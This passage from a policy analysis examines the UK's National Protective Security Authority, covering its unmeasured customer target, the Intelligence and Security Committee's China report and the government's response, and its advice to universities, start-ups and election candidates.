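The Security Industry Authority, which already licenses security guards and door staff, will enforce the Act. Its inspectors will be able to examine premises, order improvements and impose fines. The NPSA and NaCTSO can advise a concert hall on searching bags or keeping vehicles away from a queue, but only the Authority will be able to penalise the hall for breaching the Act.

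## Has the NPSA reached the organisations it was meant to help?

People outside government cannot tell whether the NPSA met its target of reaching ten times more customers by 2025, because there is no known public result, starting figure or official definition of a customer. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) covers the NPSA's first two years and describes its help with the 2024 general election, but the report's list of MI5's main achievements includes no customer figure.

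### The missing figures

A hypothetical total of 50,000 NPSA customers in 2025 would meet the target if the CPNI had served 5,000, but would be only half the target if the CPNI had served 10,000.

An accurate count would be difficult, because the NPSA delivers most of its advice through campaigns and online guidance, and people who download a booklet may not say who they work for. Secrecy is a weaker reason for not publishing a count. The committee published MI5's staff numbers (5,664.9 full-time equivalents in March 2024), and an enemy would hardly learn more from the NPSA's customer total.

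Another government team, the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), has published figures of this kind. It opened in March 2022 to help universities manage the security risks of working with foreign partners. In *Intelligence and Security Committee Report*, a written statement to Parliament, Sunak (2023) said that RCAT had dealt with more than 130 research institutions and over 350 specific queries by July 2023. That is about 22 queries a month, a modest number, but outsiders can compare it with later years. The figures don't cover the NPSA's own work.

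Even a reliable count of customers would not show whether security had improved, because a founder who reads the Secure Innovation booklet and changes nothing counts the same as one who rewrites a licensing contract because of it. The 100 or so intelligence leads that came from users of Think Before You Link in 2022 are better evidence, since each began with someone who noticed a suspicious approach and reported it. A controlled test would be better still. Researchers could send messages from a fake recruiter to staff at companies that had and had not used the app, and compare reply rates.

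Parliament was also badly placed to ask whether the NPSA had reached these organisations. Members of its Intelligence and Security Committee lost their posts when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and new members were not appointed until 16 December. As a result, no parliamentary committee had regular access to MI5's secrets for more than six months, just before the target year. The committee also reported that problems with its office's resources and governance had at times prevented it from performing its statutory functions.

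### The committee's report on China

On 13 July 2023, four months after the NPSA's launch, the Intelligence and Security Committee published the findings of an inquiry into China that it had begun in March 2019. In its summary, the committee called the level of resources the government had devoted to China's "whole-of-state" approach "completely inadequate". It used the term "whole-of-state" because Chinese companies, universities and ordinary citizens may end up helping their country's intelligence services, willingly or not. The Independent applied the phrase "completely inadequate" more broadly, to Britain's response to the threat.

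The report found that the government had served universities badly. While the committee was drafting it, academics had no point of contact in government for advice on Chinese interference. Officials had shown "very little interest" in academics' warnings and had no comprehensive list of the sensitive research that needed protection. The committee also criticised universities for often accepting the transfer of data and intellectual property as a condition of funding, and said some seemed "happy simply to take the money".

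In industry, China was acquiring technology through lawful routes such as licensing and direct investment, which the government had welcomed for economic reasons. Ordinary policy departments seemed to be responsible for dealing with this, but the committee found no evidence that they had the resources, expertise or knowledge of the threat to do it. Until recently, the intelligence agencies had not recognised that they had any responsibility for countering Chinese interference in Britain.

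### Did the NPSA answer the criticism?

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, replied on the day of publication that the committee had taken most of its evidence in 2020, before the strategies of 2021 and 2023. He listed the NPSA's creation among the steps ministers had since taken, and said it would train and advise start-ups, universities and other organisations.

Sunak's reply is strongest on advice to universities. RCAT had been answering academics' questions for sixteen months when the committee published its complaint about the lack of a contact. The NPSA supports his case less, because it inherited Trusted Research and Secure Innovation from the CPNI. Its launch alone gave universities and start-ups little that was new.

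The reply is weaker on the other findings. Sunak did not mention a general list of sensitive research. The government had extended its vetting of foreign researchers to new areas of technology, which comes closer, but vetting people does not identify which of a laboratory's projects need protection. He also said that ministers had doubled funding for the capabilities that help government understand and adapt to China, but nobody can judge whether doubling the inadequate earlier funding was enough without knowing the original sum.

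The NPSA could never stop lawful acquisitions. For that, Sunak relied on the National Security and Investment Act. In 2022–23 the government received 866 notifications under the Act and issued 15 final orders, eight of them involving a buyer linked to China. The committee welcomed the Act as overdue, but objected that ministers had kept the unit that runs it outside the committee's remit. In its 2025 report, the committee was still asking how a Commons committee without routine access to classified information could scrutinise that unit.

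In the Commons on 11 September 2023, Julian Lewis, the committee's chairman, reminded the government that it had suggested the findings might be out of date, and asked whether its full response would set out specific steps (Lewis, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister*). Ministers published the *Government response to the ISC China report* (UK Government, 2023) three days later. According to The Independent, they conceded that some Chinese action "crosses the line from influence to interference" and that Britain needed to do more.

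In their response, ministers also said that MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018, according to Civil Service World's *China ‘targeting current and former civil servants’, ministers admit*. McCallum had given the same multiple in July 2022. Either the caseload had barely grown in the fourteen months since, or ministers were using an old figure to answer a report that was itself supposedly outdated.

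Lewis welcomed the response as a substantial attempt, but said it was "misleading" to keep implying that the findings were outdated. The committee had followed developments until two months before publication, which he said was easy "given the glacial pace" of the government's China policy. That puts the cut-off at about May 2023, two months after the NPSA launched, so the committee could have taken account of the launch but had almost none of the NPSA's work to assess.

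*The ISC report on China*, an article in the magazine of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, took a position between the two. It accepted that later measures had closed some of the gaps and called for "consolidation".

### Start-ups and universities since the launch

In autumn 2023 Britain and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) launched shared advice on secure innovation. A start-up with a laboratory in Cambridge and investors in California could now refer both to the same basic principles. The advice remained voluntary in Britain, like the earlier booklet.

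There is more evidence about universities, and most of it is discouraging. WiredGov's December 2025 commentary *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* argued that academics ignore official warnings because the warnings lack powerful, immediate examples. Specialist reports tend to use anonymous cases, which few people outside the field will notice. The commentary also cited a RUSI report that found academics and security officials still divided over the risks of research collaboration.

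The criticism fits some of the NPSA's own material, such as its anonymous account of Smith's Harlow. MI5's alert of September 2026 was much closer to what the commentary called for, because it named a Chinese institute. However, academics with links to Britain had worked on the institute's projects before the alert was issued.

*One Network, Two Systems*, a ukctransparency study of cyber security research, was harsher. It called Britain's safeguards, including Trusted Research and RCAT, "advisory, fragmented, and focused on individuals rather than institutions". It found that British and Chinese institutions had set up nearly half of their current cyber partnerships since 2020. The largest, between Queen Mary University of London and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, has produced more than 9,600 graduates with degrees from both universities and 465 joint papers in computer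 science. Many of the Beijing staff involved also do defence research.

The growth in partnerships is weak evidence against the NPSA. The count starts three years before its launch, and Trusted Research is meant to make collaboration safer, so a university could follow the advice and still sign an agreement with a Chinese partner. The study's criticism also covers the vetting of foreign researchers, which is not advisory, because the government can use it to keep someone out of a laboratory.

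More damagingly, the study also presents evidence that defence work and affiliations had disappeared from the online profiles of academics in China. A British professor who followed the guidance carefully and checked a potential partner's public record might therefore find nothing wrong. Reaching more professors with the same guidance would not solve this problem.

### Politicians and election candidates

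The NPSA did not include politicians in the list of sectors it gave at its launch, but they have become a prominent part of its audience. Before the 2024 general election, MI5 and the NPSA gave candidates videos and guidance on their personal safety. They also advised on protecting queues of pedestrians and screening suspect packages at polling stations, and taught people to recognise malicious activity by foreign states. The work drew on the NPSA's expertise in countering both terrorists, who might attack a polling station queue, and spies, who might target a candidate.

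The NPSA's work grew in October 2025, after prosecutors dropped a case under the Official Secrets Act. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced on 13 October that the NPSA would take further steps to protect democratic institutions from foreign interference (Hansard, *Security Update*). The authority issued new guidance for people in politics that month.

In his 18 November statement, *China Espionage*, Jarvis (2025) promised several protective security campaigns to build on the guidance. Political parties and the devolved governments would receive tailored briefings by the end of the year, and candidates in the devolved and local elections of May 2026 would get their own guidance in January. According to Hansard, he told members of Parliament in March 2026 that they "should have seen" what the NPSA and NCSC had published for them, but this does not show how many had read it.

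Politicians are probably the easiest of the NPSA's new customers to reach. Parliament has a fixed number of members and its own security staff, and officials know every candidate's name. Start-up founders who might one day interest a foreign intelligence service are harder to reach because nobody has a similar list of them.

### Terrorism, money and scrutiny

The NPSA continued the older work on terrorism after its remit widened. Its *Future Research Requirements* (2023), published eight months after the launch, lists terrorism and state threats as the dangers the NPSA's research must stay ahead of. NPSA staff test new security products, and the document invites companies and universities to develop the products that will follow them.

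The NPSA also supports the market for private advice by sponsoring the Register of Security Engineers and Specialists, which seems to descend from the engineers' register that the CPNI helped launch in 2009. Under an agreement with the register, NaCTSO planned a voluntary list of counter-terrorism specialists whom businesses could consult, with applications due to open from spring 2026, according to ProtectUK. Venues preparing for Martyn's Law are likely to hire such specialists, and the list could help them identify qualified ones.

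MI5 as a whole devoted slightly more of its operational effort to countering terrorism in the NPSA's first year. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the share devoted to state threats fell from 29 per cent in March 2023 to 27 per cent a year later, while the share devoted to terrorism, including terrorism related to Northern Ireland, rose from 71 to 73 per cent. MI5's staff grew by about 5 per cent over the same period, so the number of people working on state threats probably changed little.

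These figures do not list protective security separately. In 2006/07, the year the CPNI opened, the committee put protective security at 10 per cent of MI5's effort. Outsiders therefore know less about the scale of the NPSA's work than they once knew about the CPNI's.

In November 2025, Jarvis told the Commons that the government would spend £130 million on countering state threats. Several bodies will share the money, and he did not say how much the NPSA would get, so it is unclear whether its share could pay for a large expansion of advice to companies or only a few more campaigns.

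Two parliamentary committees have since pressed ministers on related problems. In January 2026 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) said it was "not yet convinced" that the government had accepted internally that China could be both an economic partner and a threat to national security. The NPSA's advisers have to work with that ambiguity, because founders they warn about Chinese investors may hear from another part of government that Chinese investment is welcome.

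The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy criticised the government for being too opaque about security and engaging too little with the organisations whose help it needed. It recommended annual progress updates on the commitments in the government's security strategies. These updates could include how many customers the NPSA had in March 2023, how many it has now, and whom it counts as a customer.
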